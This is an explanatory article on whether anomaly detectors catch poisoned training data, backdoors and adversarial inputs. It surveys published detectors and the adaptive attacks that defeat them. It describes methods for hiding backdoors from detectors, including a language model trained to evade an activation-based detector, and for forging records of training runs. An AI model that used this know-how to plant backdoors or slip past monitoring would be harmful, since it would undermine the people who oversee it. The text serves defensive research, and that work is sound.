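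It also removes many good photos. An engineer who doesn't know which label the attacker chose has to clean all ten. If she allows for 250 poisoned photos per label, the method removes 375 from each, or 3,750 in total. If only 250 of these are poisoned, its precision is at most 6.7%, and it discards at least 3,500 good photos, or 7% of all the good photos. The networks' accuracy on ordinary photos stayed between 92% and 93%, but an average like this can hide losses in small groups.

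A related method, activation clustering, divides each label's records into two groups. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a poisoned network gives the same label for two different reasons. For example, it labels one picture a speed-limit sign because it looks like one, and another because it looks like a stop sign with a sticker. The method takes activations from the network's last inner layer, reduces them to ten numbers per record, and groups the records with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

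The algorithm always produces two clusters, whether or not there is any poison, so the defender has to decide whether either one is poisoned. The quickest way is to compare their sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, though some split 70 to 30, while poisoned classes split into one large cluster and one small one. A more reliable test is to train a new network without one of the clusters and see how it labels the records left out. It should mostly agree with the existing labels if the records are legitimate, but if they are stop signs with stickers, it should classify most of them as stop signs despite their labels.

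On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the pixels. The accuracy was 100% for traffic signs and film reviews. In the poisoned film reviews, a person could see at once that something was wrong, because one cluster held 479 reviews labelled negative whose most typical words included "good", "fun" and the trigger, a made-up signature.

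Both methods also found the poison in mixed classes, perhaps because a network doesn't need to learn the difference between two kinds of record with the same label. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one label, "pets", and Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9. Neither method needs trusted data, which is a big advantage over the filter Paudice and colleagues tested.

### Poisoned records that do not separate

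In all of these tests, the poisoned records had visible triggers and wrong labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images show no trigger and have labels that look right to a person. The researchers ran spectral signatures on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and let the method flag 135. They also gave it an advantage by specifying which class contained the poison. For most of the pairs of classes they tried, it found none of the poisoned images, and at best it found about half.

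Picking 135 images at random would find about 17 poisoned ones on average. So in most cases the poisoned images had lower anomaly scores than many of the clean ones, and removing the outliers slightly raised the share of poisoned images in the remaining data.

Visible triggers can be hard to detect too. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean images don't separate well if the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on a CIFAR-10 image. But Tran and colleagues included single-pixel triggers in their tests on the same dataset and removed most of the poisoned images. Whether such a trigger can be detected may depend on the network and the detection method.

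Chen and colleagues considered whether an attacker could evade activation clustering. The attacker would have to make poisoned records produce activations like those of clean ones, without controlling how the defender trains the network. They saw no obvious way to do this, but called for more research.

In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) first confirmed that poisoned and clean records separate in a network's activations for a wide range of existing attacks. They then designed backdoors that still worked but made the separation much weaker, and defences that relied on separation did poorly against them.

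*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every defence of this kind depends on an assumption about the data or the attack, because without one it isn't clear what counts as a backdoor. If 1% of the dog photos in a collection show the same red collar, a network may learn that the collar means "dog". An attacker may have planted those photos, or one dog owner may have uploaded them all. As with the age of -1, you can't tell which from the records alone.

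### Checking the training run

A scientist may publish a model and say that she trained it on an agreed dataset, and a colleague may want to check this. In *SciCheck* (November 2026), Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues tried to check such claims by applying anomaly detection to the training process.

A neural network learns in thousands of small steps. Each step uses a batch of records to compute a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters to reduce the loss. SciCheck records about 15 statistics per step, such as the size of the gradient and the current loss. The colleague trains a network of the same design on data he trusts, builds a profile from the statistics from that run, and compares the scientist's run with it to look for anomalies.

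The researchers trained three kinds of small network and simulated scientists who cheated. In the label-poisoned runs, 10% to 50% of the training records had wrong labels, or inverted pixels for a network that reconstructs images instead of labelling them. In the fabricated runs, the scientist stopped training early and filled in the remaining statistics with slightly altered copies of her earlier, genuine ones.

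SciCheck's main anomaly detector separated label-poisoned runs from honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 for one kind of network and 1.00 for another. For fabricated runs, none of the three detectors tested scored above 0.56, barely better than chance. The fabricated runs used statistics copied from honest training, so they contained almost nothing unusual to detect.

Even an almost perfect ranking didn't guarantee detection. The main detector's original threshold was so lenient that it rejected almost no runs of any kind. With better thresholds, the detector caught more, but it still did much worse overall than the AUROCs for label poisoning might suggest, partly because the overall results also included fabricated runs.

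SciCheck therefore adds a spot-check that repeats parts of the computation. During training, the scientist saves the network's state at regular intervals and enters a digital fingerprint of each saved state in a record that she can't change later. The colleague then picks some segments of 50 steps at random. For each one, he loads the saved starting state, repeats the steps on the agreed data, and compares his final weights with hers:

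error = distance between his final weights and hers / distance his weights moved during the segment

If she did the work honestly, the error should be close to zero, though it may not be exactly zero because some graphics chips give slightly different results each time. The colleague measures this variation on his own run and sets a tolerance. If she never computed the segment and saved the same state for its start and end, the error is 1.

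Suppose she fabricated a share s of the segments and he checks k of them. She passes only if he happens to pick honest segments every time, so

chance of passing ≤ (1 − s)^k

| Share fabricated | Limit for 10 checks | Fabricated runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The highest figure, 49%, came from one kind of network, and most of the excess over 35% was due to unlucky random picks. In one case, however, the tolerance was so loose that a partly fabricated segment passed. To catch at least 95% of runs that are 10% fabricated, the colleague needs 29 checks, which would take a few seconds for networks this small. His reference run takes much longer, and the whole procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the network again.

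The spot-check caught every label-poisoned run, because the colleague repeated the steps with the correct labels and got different weights. But this works only if he has a clean copy of the data. If the agreed dataset is already poisoned, he and the original trainer both train on it, their weights match, and the run passes. The bank could use the check to confirm that a contractor had trained a model on the file the bank supplied, but not to find out whether that file was already poisoned.

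The scientist could also tamper with a single segment, for example to plant a backdoor. Ten checks would then catch her only 1.5% to 12% of the time, depending on the length of the run. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test records forged to pass the spot-check, although earlier research has shown that such forgeries are possible against a similar scheme.

### Detecting a known tool

Detection is much easier when the defender has a copy of the attacker's tool. Nightshade is a free program from the University of Chicago that artists can run on their pictures before posting them online, to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. It changes each picture slightly, so that image generators trained on enough of them learn the wrong associations and may draw a cat when a user asks for a dog.

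Anyone can download Nightshade, run it on thousands of ordinary pictures, and train a detector on the original and altered versions. The detector learns how this one tool changes a picture, so it doesn't need a profile of normal data. In *LightShed* (2025), Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues took this approach and detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy.

The base-rate problem remains. If one picture in 10,000 had been altered with Nightshade and the detector wrongly flagged 0.02% of the others, about two out of three flags would be false. A company with billions of pictures may not mind losing 0.02% of them. An attacker who writes his own program and keeps it private is harder to catch, because the defender has no examples to learn from and has to look for outliers instead.

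## Can an anomaly detector recognise a single adversarial input?

A poisoned dataset contains many bad records, so a defender can compare them with one another. An adversarial example may arrive alone, at a model that nobody has tampered with. Suppose the bank lets customers upload photographs of cheques, and a neural network reads the amounts. A fraudster slightly changes the pixels of one photograph so that the network reads 900, though a clerk would still read 100. The detector has to judge that photograph using only the image and the network's response to it.

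Detectors can often recognise a single adversarial input if the attacker doesn't know about them. If the attacker does know, most detectors fail almost completely, and one of the stronger recent ones still misses more than half of the attacks in most tests.

### The off-manifold hypothesis

A CIFAR-10 photo has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Almost any random list of 3,072 numbers looks like static. The lists that look like a frog or a truck fill a tiny part of the space of all possible lists, which researchers picture as a thin, curved sheet called the data manifold. The hypothesis is that natural images lie on or near this sheet and that an attack pushes an image off it, into a region where the network has learned nothing and its answers are unreliable.

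*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) gives this as the reason distance from clean training data should reveal an attack. *GeoDetect* (2026) similarly argues that, in models that handle images and text together, an adversarial example should lie farther on average from a random clean image than an unaltered image does.

The simplest detector built on this idea applies principal component analysis to the pixels. Natural images hardly vary along the last components, so an image with large values on them looks suspicious.

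A density detector uses the activations of the network's last hidden layer instead. It uses kernel density estimation to measure how common activations like the new image's are among training images with the label the network chose for it.

Another detector uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. The defender leaves it on after training and runs the same image through the network about 30 times. A natural image should get the same answer each time, while an adversarial one may depend on a fragile combination of parts. The detector measures the disagreement between the outputs F(x), which are lists of probabilities:

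U(x) = average of ‖F(x)‖² − ‖average of F(x)‖²

U is 0 if every run gives the same output, and 0.5 if half the runs assign probability 1 to one label and the other half assign probability 1 to another. With a threshold of 0.02, one run out of 30 switching completely to another label is enough to flag the input.

Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly an image gains neighbours as you look farther away. On a flat sheet, doubling the distance brings in four times as many points, and in a solid block it brings in eight times as many. The detector estimates the number of dimensions from the distances r₁ to r_k between the image and its k nearest reference images:

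LID = −k / (sum over i of log(rᵢ / r_k))

An image whose four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 gets an estimate of 1.7. If the distances are 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the estimate is 8.5. A point just off the sheet has no very close neighbours, so its estimate should be high.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. At each layer of the network, the detector fits a Gaussian distribution to the activations from each class of training images and measures how far the new image's activations are from the nearest distribution. A simple classifier then combines the distances from all the layers.

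The defender can also generate many adversarial examples and train a second network to tell them from clean images, using either the pixels or the first network's activations. The defender then does not have to decide in advance what makes an adversarial image unusual.

### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Three used a second network or an extra "adversarial" label, and three used principal components. The other four used density, dropout, blurring, and maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole batches. Local intrinsic dimensionality and the Mahalanobis detector were published after this test.

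The researchers used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, and considered three attackers. The first didn't know there was a detector. The second knew everything about it, including its parameters. The third knew what type of detector it was and how the defender had trained it, but didn't have the detector or its exact training data. Each attacker tried to make the classifier give a particular wrong label while changing the image as little as possible.

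Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, often because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. One detector, a second network that read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of attacks made with quick methods such as the fast gradient sign method, which alters an image in one step. Against a stronger attack it caught 81%, with a false-alarm rate of 28%. At those rates, if one image in 1,000 were adversarial, only about one in 350 of the images it flagged would be adversarial.

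Two detectors trained on the images themselves caught at least 98% of the stronger attacks on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they needed a false-alarm rate of 40% to catch 70%. A detector that used the principal components of the inner layers caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms in its designers' test. Against the stronger attack on CIFAR-10, its first stage caught 56% at a false-alarm rate of 40%, which is not much better than flagging images at random.

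The detector based on the principal components of the pixels did work on MNIST, but because of how the dataset's images are laid out, which has little to do with adversarial examples. MNIST's digits sit in the middle of the picture, so pixels near the border are almost always blank. The last principal components consist mainly of these border pixels. A typical attack makes some of them slightly grey, which gives the last components an unusual weight. On CIFAR-10, where the pictures fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between normal and adversarial images. An attacker who knew about the check could also evade it on MNIST by not changing those components.

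On MNIST, the density detector caught attackers who did not know about it, but it failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical than their originals, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. This is probably because the detector compares an image only with images of the label the network has chosen. The original might be an odd-looking frog whose activations differ from those of most frogs. To make the network answer "truck", the attack moves the activations towards those of trucks, and may well move them into a region where truck activations are dense.

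Dropout did best, catching 75% of the stronger attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

### Attackers who knew about the detectors

An adaptive attacker searches for a small change to the image that makes the classifier wrong while the detector still accepts the image. Carlini and Wagner ran this attack against each detector and measured how much larger the change had to be to fool both. The table shows the results for four detectors on MNIST. The size is the total change to the image, with each pixel's brightness running from 0 to 1, and the last column spreads that total evenly over the 784 pixels.

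| Detector on MNIST | Average size of the change | Equivalent change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 7% |
| Classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" label | 2.26 | 8% |
| Separate second network | 2.31 | 8% |
| Dropout | 3.68 | 13% |
| Density | 3.81 | 14% |

People begin to notice that something is wrong with the digits when the changes are large enough to beat the density and dropout detectors. On CIFAR-10, the dropout detector forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger, but they were still too small to see. The second network that read the inner layers raised the average change on CIFAR-10 only from 0.17 to 0.23, or from 0.3% to 0.4% per colour value.

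Five of the ten detectors made the classifier no harder to fool. Three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. On CIFAR-10, the researchers got past every detector with changes people could not see.

When Carlini and Wagner first tried an adaptive attack on dropout, the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to a weakness in their attack, fixed it, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, dropout would have looked like a fairly good defence against adaptive attackers.

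Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't help much either. To simulate the attacker with partial knowledge, the researchers split the training data in half, built a substitute detector from one half, and attacked that. The resulting images fooled the classifier with the extra label 98% of the time, the same rate as for an undefended classifier, with changes only 4% larger. Images made to fool one dropout network also fooled another 90% of the time, or 98% with changes about 15% larger.

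One of the ten methods tried to restrict the attacker rather than detect adversarial inputs. It trained the classifier on only the first 25 principal components, so changes in the other directions had no effect. Fooling this classifier took nearly three times as much change as fooling the same kind of network trained on all 784 components. But even without a defence, a convolutional network, the usual type for images, was more accurate and harder to fool. The comparison with a weak network had made the defence look better than it was.

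Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial images from natural ones. Such a property may exist, but their work shows that the properties these detectors relied on were specific to particular attacks or datasets. An attacker who can adjust 3,072 numbers has many ways to fool the classifier, so it is not surprising that some of them also pass the detector's test.

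Later defences did little better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers got past seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018. Another team then got past all thirteen defences it examined, which were published between 2018 and 2020. Not all of these were detectors, but detecting adversarial images can be nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

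### The Mahalanobis detector under attack

Lee and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who knew its parameters. They generated images whose activations lay as close as possible to the centre of a chosen class. The images looked like random noise, but the classifier put them in that class. The researchers reported that an extra processing step was very useful for detecting them.

But a cheque fraudster can't submit random noise, because he has to start from a photograph of a cheque and keep it looking like one. The test didn't include that requirement, so it provides little evidence of how the detector would do against the usual kind of adversarial example.

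Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked a simplified Mahalanobis detector that ignores correlations between activations. They changed each colour value in real pictures by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, or about 3%, and set the detector's threshold to give a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The detector missed every successful adversarial image on CIFAR-10, 97% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 99.7% on STL-10, a set of larger photos.

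On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 0.006, far worse than random scoring. The attack had made nearly every adversarial image score as more normal than nearly every clean one. Lowering the threshold to catch the attacks would therefore flag almost all of the clean images first.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers still don't test their detectors against an adaptive attacker, meaning one who tries to evade the detector. *FeatureLens* (2025) computes statistics from an image and passes them to a simple classifier. Its three test scenarios cover familiar attacks, unfamiliar attacks, and pictures designed to make a chatbot break its rules, but not adaptive attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector for models that handle images and text. It splits the model's activations into simpler features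 and looks for those associated with attacks. The researchers set the threshold for 2% false alarms, which is good practice, and tested the detector on new datasets and new attacks, but none of their three settings includes an adaptive attacker.

Tests on unfamiliar attacks are useful because they can show whether a detector has learned to recognise only one attack tool. But the attackers in these tests still try to fool only the classifier, not the detector.

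*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested its detector, which looks for inconsistencies between the layers of a network, against an adaptive attacker. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector on its own had a robust accuracy of 21% to 23%, depending on how the attacker balanced fooling the classifier against evading the detector. Robust accuracy is roughly the share of attacked images that fail to do both, so the attacker succeeded more than three times out of four.

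*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that performed better. It is designed for models such as CLIP, which measure how well a picture matches a piece of text. The detector compares each picture with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and so on. An attack that makes the model mistake a ship for a frog may also change how well the picture matches phrases unrelated to ships or frogs. The detector condenses the 70 matches into 43 numbers, some of which measure how much slightly blurring or shifting the picture changes the matches. A small network then classifies the picture as clean or adversarial.

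On CIFAR-10, this detector's AUROC was between 0.98 and nearly 1 when it was trained on the same type of attack, and between 0.90 and 0.98 when it wasn't. Against attackers who knew about the detector, its AUROC fell to between 0.77 and 0.82. In the same test, detectors based on nearest neighbours, density, Mahalanobis distance and local intrinsic dimensionality had average AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.69.

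The figure for the Mahalanobis distance is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.006 that the same two researchers published a month later, also for CIFAR-10 and an attacker who knew about the detector. The classifiers and the versions of the detector were different, which may explain some of the gap, but the earlier attack may also have been much weaker. If so, a stronger attack might also reduce the response-profile detector's AUROC to well below 0.77.

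The later paper, *Learning to Verify*, proposes a detector that trains against adaptive attacks from the start. The defender copies the classifier and keeps the original fixed. He then repeatedly generates images that fool both networks, and trains the copy, called the verifier, to give the correct label anyway. When a new image arrives, the classifier picks a label and the verifier gives a probability for that label:

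anomaly score = 1 − verifier's probability for the classifier's label

With 5% false alarms, the verifier caught 39% to 47% of adaptive attacks that kept every colour value within the 3% limit. None of the other detectors in the study caught more than 2.4%. Training on adaptive attacks accounts for nearly all of the improvement. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, it reduced the share of attacks that got through from 99.8% to 54%. Guiding the training with typical patterns of activation, the idea in the paper's subtitle, made the verifier more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images but slightly worse at catching attacks.

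The verifier did much worse against an attack that limits the total change to the image rather than the change to each value. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 2.7% of these attacks at 5% false alarms, fewer than flagging images at random would have caught. The verifier had never trained on this kind of attack, but the attacker was also allowed to change the image more. The limit on the total was 3.0, whereas changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 3% gives a total of only 1.7. For STL-10 images at their original size of 96 × 96 pixels, the same calculation gives 5.2. The verifier caught 62% of the attacks on STL-10, which suggests that the size of the permitted change matters as well as its type.

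*GraphRectify* (2026), by the same pair, adapts a trained detector to a new classifier. Without adaptation, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.30 on the new classifier, worse than guessing. So if the bank updates its cheque reader, it can't assume that the old detector still works. With adaptation, the average rose to 0.88 against four attacks that took the detector into account. As with SciCheck's training runs, though, a good ranking didn't guarantee good decisions, and the detector was right about only 71% of images at the fixed threshold.

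Harmless changes to a file can also cause false alarms. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a check for attacks that looked for unstable answers across several programs that identify faked pictures. Ordinary JPEG compression produced the same kind of instability as an attack. Most photographs on phones and websites are JPEG files, so such a check could raise a very large number of false alarms.

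### Functional attribution

Most of these detectors rely on the network's activations or outputs, which the attacker can influence. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, April 2026) instead tests whether the network uses the same internal mechanisms for a new input as for inputs the defender trusts.

Suppose the network recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings. If you damage the part that responds to wings, the network gets worse on every ordinary picture of an aeroplane. A picture that the network calls an aeroplane for some other reason should be affected differently. The method works as follows:

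1. The defender collects a set of trusted images, on which he believes the network works normally.
2. A program makes many slightly altered versions of the network by nudging its parameters at random, while keeping them close to their trained values.
3. For each version, it records the loss on every trusted image and on the new one. The true label of the new image is unknown, so the program uses the label that the original network chose.
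4. It calculates how closely the new image's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted images. A low correlation means that the trusted images don't explain the network's answer, and the detector flags the image.

For image classifiers, the researchers often average the correlations within each class and keep the highest average, because a normal picture of an aeroplane needs to resemble only other pictures of aeroplanes.

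The idea builds on influence functions, which estimate how much one training example affects a model's behaviour on another input. *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (2019) applied them to adversarial images. The newer method needs no access to the original training data.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues developed it mainly to find inputs that trigger backdoors. They rated defences on a scale where 0.5 means no effect and 1 means the defence stops the backdoor without loss of accuracy. Across 25 combinations of dataset and attack, their best version for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. For each detector that screens inputs, they chose the threshold that gave the best rating, which an engineer can't do in advance.

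They also tested four standard attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps | 0.98 |
| AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks | 0.97 |
| Square, which only queries the classifier | 0.89 |
| Fast gradient sign method, which takes one step | 0.88 |

Unlike the detectors of 2017, this one did better on the strong attacks than on the one-step attack. But for this test the researchers used a version that needs all of the test images at once, rather than judging them one at a time. It arranges the images on a map by how closely their losses move together, then measures each image's distance to the nearest trusted ones. Many adversarial images from the same attack may form a group on the map, which makes them easier to spot, but a single adversarial image, like the fraudster's single cheque, would have no such group.

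The researchers didn't test functional attribution against an adaptive attacker on adversarial images, and they describe their evidence on these images as preliminary. They also tested a language model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors, and functional attribution detected the backdoor perfectly. But that model had learned to evade a Mahalanobis detector, so the result doesn't show how well functional attribution would work against an attacker trying to evade it.

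Their theoretical explanation also fits backdoors better than adversarial examples. They argue that a hidden behaviour has to rely on parameters that hardly affect normal inputs, because otherwise it would noticeably damage the network's ordinary performance. An attacker who plants a backdoor changes the network in this way, but an adversarial example leaves the network unchanged, so it is less clear why the network would process the altered picture with a separate set of parameters.

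Ordinary but unfamiliar images can also look anomalous. When the researchers gave a CIFAR-10 classifier images from other datasets, slightly modified versions of the method separated them from familiar ones with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94. A flag could therefore mean only that the bank has received a foreign cheque with an unusual layout.

The trusted set also has to be fairly clean. In a backdoor test, the AUROC of the version that averages by class fell from 0.997 to 0.88 when 5% of the trusted images contained the attack's trigger. The method is slow, taking about 0.12 seconds per image on a powerful graphics chip with 2,000 altered networks, though 250 detected backdoors nearly as well. The researchers suggest running a faster detector first and applying theirs only to the inputs it flags, but any attack the faster detector misses would then get past both.

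### When catching unaware attackers is enough

A detector that catches only unaware attackers can still be worth using. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 cheque photographs a day, of which ten are adversarial. Eight come from people who downloaded a tool and know nothing about the bank's detector, and two come from adaptive attackers. The detector catches 98% of the first group and none of the second, and it wrongly flags 1% of legitimate photographs. These numbers are invented, but they are in line with the better results above.

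The detector flags about 1,008 photographs a day, of which only eight are attacks. But a clerk can settle each one at a glance, because the alteration fools the network but not a person. If a glance costs the bank $0.10 and a misread cheque costs $800, the bank spends about $100 a day to prevent about $6,300 in losses, though it still loses $1,600 a day to the adaptive attackers.

The benefit depends on how many attackers remain unaware:

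overall detection rate = share unaware × detection rate for them + share adaptive × detection rate for them

Here that is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 0%, or 78%. If half of the attackers adapt, it falls to 49%, and if all of them do, it falls to zero, while the bank still pays for 1,000 glances a day. Fraudsters whose cheques keep getting rejected may work out that there is a detector. Once they guess its type, they may not need its parameters, as Carlini and Wagner's tests with substitute detectors showed. The bank's records of past catches won't reveal that attackers have adapted, because the attacks that get through don't appear in them. The bank needs another source, such as a clerk who checks a random sample of the accepted photographs.

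An attacker may also have to make larger changes to evade a detector, as with the dropout and density detectors on MNIST. People notice larger changes more easily, but that helps the bank only if somebody looks at the pictures. A self-driving car usually has nobody checking each sign it reads, and one misread stop sign can kill someone. A detector that stops eight attackers out of ten may not be enough for the car, especially if the other two can sell their method to the rest.

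## How believable is a claim to detect adversarial inputs?

Carlini and Wagner had to design a separate attack for almost every detector they broke. A reader deciding whether to trust a new detector can start with a simpler check that uses the results reported in its paper. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) compares detectors with robust classifiers, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly.

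Tramèr begins with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier still labels 90% of photos correctly when an attacker changes each colour value by up to 4 of its 255 brightness levels. The second is that a detector withstands changes of up to 8 levels on 90% of photos, where it may reject an altered photo instead of labelling it. Specialists would doubt the first claim, because the best classifier trained without extra photos reached only about 79%. Tramèr proves that the second claim implies the first if there is no limit on the classifier's computing time, even though the second sounds more plausible because detecting an alteration seems easier than labelling the altered photo correctly.

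### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

A classifier's robust risk is the share of items that an attacker can make it mislabel with a change of size e or less:

robust risk = share of items x for which some x′ within distance e of x gets a wrong label

In this argument, a detector is a system that either labels an item or rejects it. Its risk is

robust risk with rejection = share of items x for which the system rejects or mislabels x itself, or accepts some x′ within distance e of x and mislabels it

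Rejecting an altered item is acceptable, but rejecting a clean one counts as an error, because otherwise a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Robust accuracy is 100% minus the risk.

Suppose the bank has a detector that withstands changes of size e. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that withstands changes of size e/2:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts the image, use its label.
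2. If it rejects the image, search all images within distance e/2 for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, pick a label at random.

Suppose e is 8 levels and a fraudster changes a photograph of a cheque by at most 4 levels. If the new classifier misreads the altered photograph, one of three things has happened.

- The detector accepted the altered photograph and misread it. The change was less than 8 levels, so the detector failed on this cheque.
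- The detector rejected the altered photograph, but the search found a nearby image that it accepted and misread. That image is within 4 levels of the altered photograph, which is within 4 levels of the original. It is therefore within 8 levels of the original, and again the detector failed.
- The search found nothing and the random guess was wrong. But the original photograph is within 4 levels of the altered one, so the search included it. The detector must have rejected the honest original, which also counts as a failure.

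The classifier therefore fails only on cheques where the detector also fails, so its robust risk at e/2 is no higher than the detector's at e. It is at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered photographs, because it copies every label the detector gives.

This classifier would require too much computation for anyone to run. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photo can change by up to 4 levels in either direction, each has up to nine possible values, so there are up to about 10^2,931 images to search. Faster search methods exist, but none reliably finds an accepted image if the detector is a neural network.

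The same reasoning appears in error-correcting codes, which protect messages from noise. Suppose a sender transmits either 00000 or 11111. If noise flips one to four digits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither codeword. If it flips at most two, the receiver can also correct the error by choosing the nearer codeword, so 01001 becomes 00000. A code that detects up to four errors can therefore correct up to two. In Tramèr's proof, the clean image is the codeword and the attacker's change is the noise.

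The theorem also works in reverse. Given a classifier that withstands changes of size e/2, the bank can build a detector that withstands changes of size e. The detector searches all images within e/2 of the one it receives, and rejects that image if the classifier labels any of them differently. If it accepts an altered cheque with the wrong amount, the classifier must give that wrong amount to every image within e/2 of the altered one. This includes the image halfway back to the original, which is also within e/2 of the original, so the classifier wasn't robust on that cheque.

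This detector is less accurate on clean images because it rejects them whenever a small change would alter the classifier's answer. If a classifier reads 95% of unaltered cheques correctly but withstands attacks on only 79%, the detector accepts and correctly reads only 79% of unaltered cheques. The first construction does not lose accuracy in this way.

### Checking a published claim

Most papers don't give the robust risk with rejection, but a reader can calculate an upper limit for it:

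robust risk with rejection ≤ false-alarm rate + miss rate + ordinary error rate

The miss rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector accepts, and the ordinary error rate is the share of clean images that the classifier mislabels. Some images may fail in more than one way, so the true risk can be lower than the sum, which would make the paper's claim even stronger than the calculation suggests.

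Tramèr examines a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, its classifier had an ordinary error rate of 5%. Against an adaptive attacker, the detector missed 19% of adversarial images with a false-alarm rate of 20%. These three rates add up to 44%, so the implied robust accuracy is at least 56%. The attacker could make a total change of up to 4.0 to each image, so Tramèr compares the 56% with the robust accuracy of classifiers against a total change of up to 2.0. The best such classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10%.

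Either the detector implied a huge advance in classification or the attack used to test it was too weak. Tramèr thinks a weak attack is much more likely. On MNIST, the same paper allowed a total change of 8.9 per image, which is more than the average distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label. An attacker could therefore often replace a 3 with a genuine picture of an 8, which no detector could identify as adversarial.

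He repeated the calculation for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the paper's results implied a classifier more robust than the leading one he used for comparison. These are some of the figures.

| Detector | Dataset | Largest change | Implied robust accuracy | Classifier at half the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | 4.2 in total | 99% | 72% |
| Density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 in total | 43% | 36% |
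| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20 levels | 81% | 59% |
| Statistical test by Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 66% | 79% |

The test by Roth and colleagues is one of the two whose claimed results didn't exceed the classifier's, but its modest claim could still be false. Among the other 12, the size of the gap varies a lot. One detector implied 7% where the classifier had 5%, which is hardly suspicious. Tramèr chose detectors partly because their papers gave usable error rates, so 12 out of 14 may not be typical of the field.

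Most of the 14 papers had not tested an adaptive attacker.

Certified defences avoid this problem because they include a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can succeed. One certified detector had a robust accuracy of 37% for changes of up to 8 levels, and a certified classifier had 39% for changes of up to 4. When both limits were doubled, the detector had 32% and the classifier 33%. These results are close to what the theorem predicts, but they cover only one pair of systems. Tramèr also notes that the theorem is less informative about certified defences, because someone with unlimited computation could certify a classifier by checking every image within the limit.

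### More recent figures

Classifiers have improved since then, so a detector's claimed robustness must now be higher to be suspicious. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of strong attacks. In late 2020, its best CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 66% for changes of up to 8 levels. The record later rose to 71%, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised it to 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. These figures are the ones to compare with claims that a detector withstands changes of 16 levels, because a detector is compared with a classifier tested at half the distance.

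Bartoldson and colleagues also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however large the models and datasets become. In a small study, they estimated that people would reach about 90% too. About a tenth of the altered images no longer appeared to match their original labels. A detector with a claimed robust accuracy of 95% at 16 levels would therefore imply a classifier more accurate than people at 8 levels.

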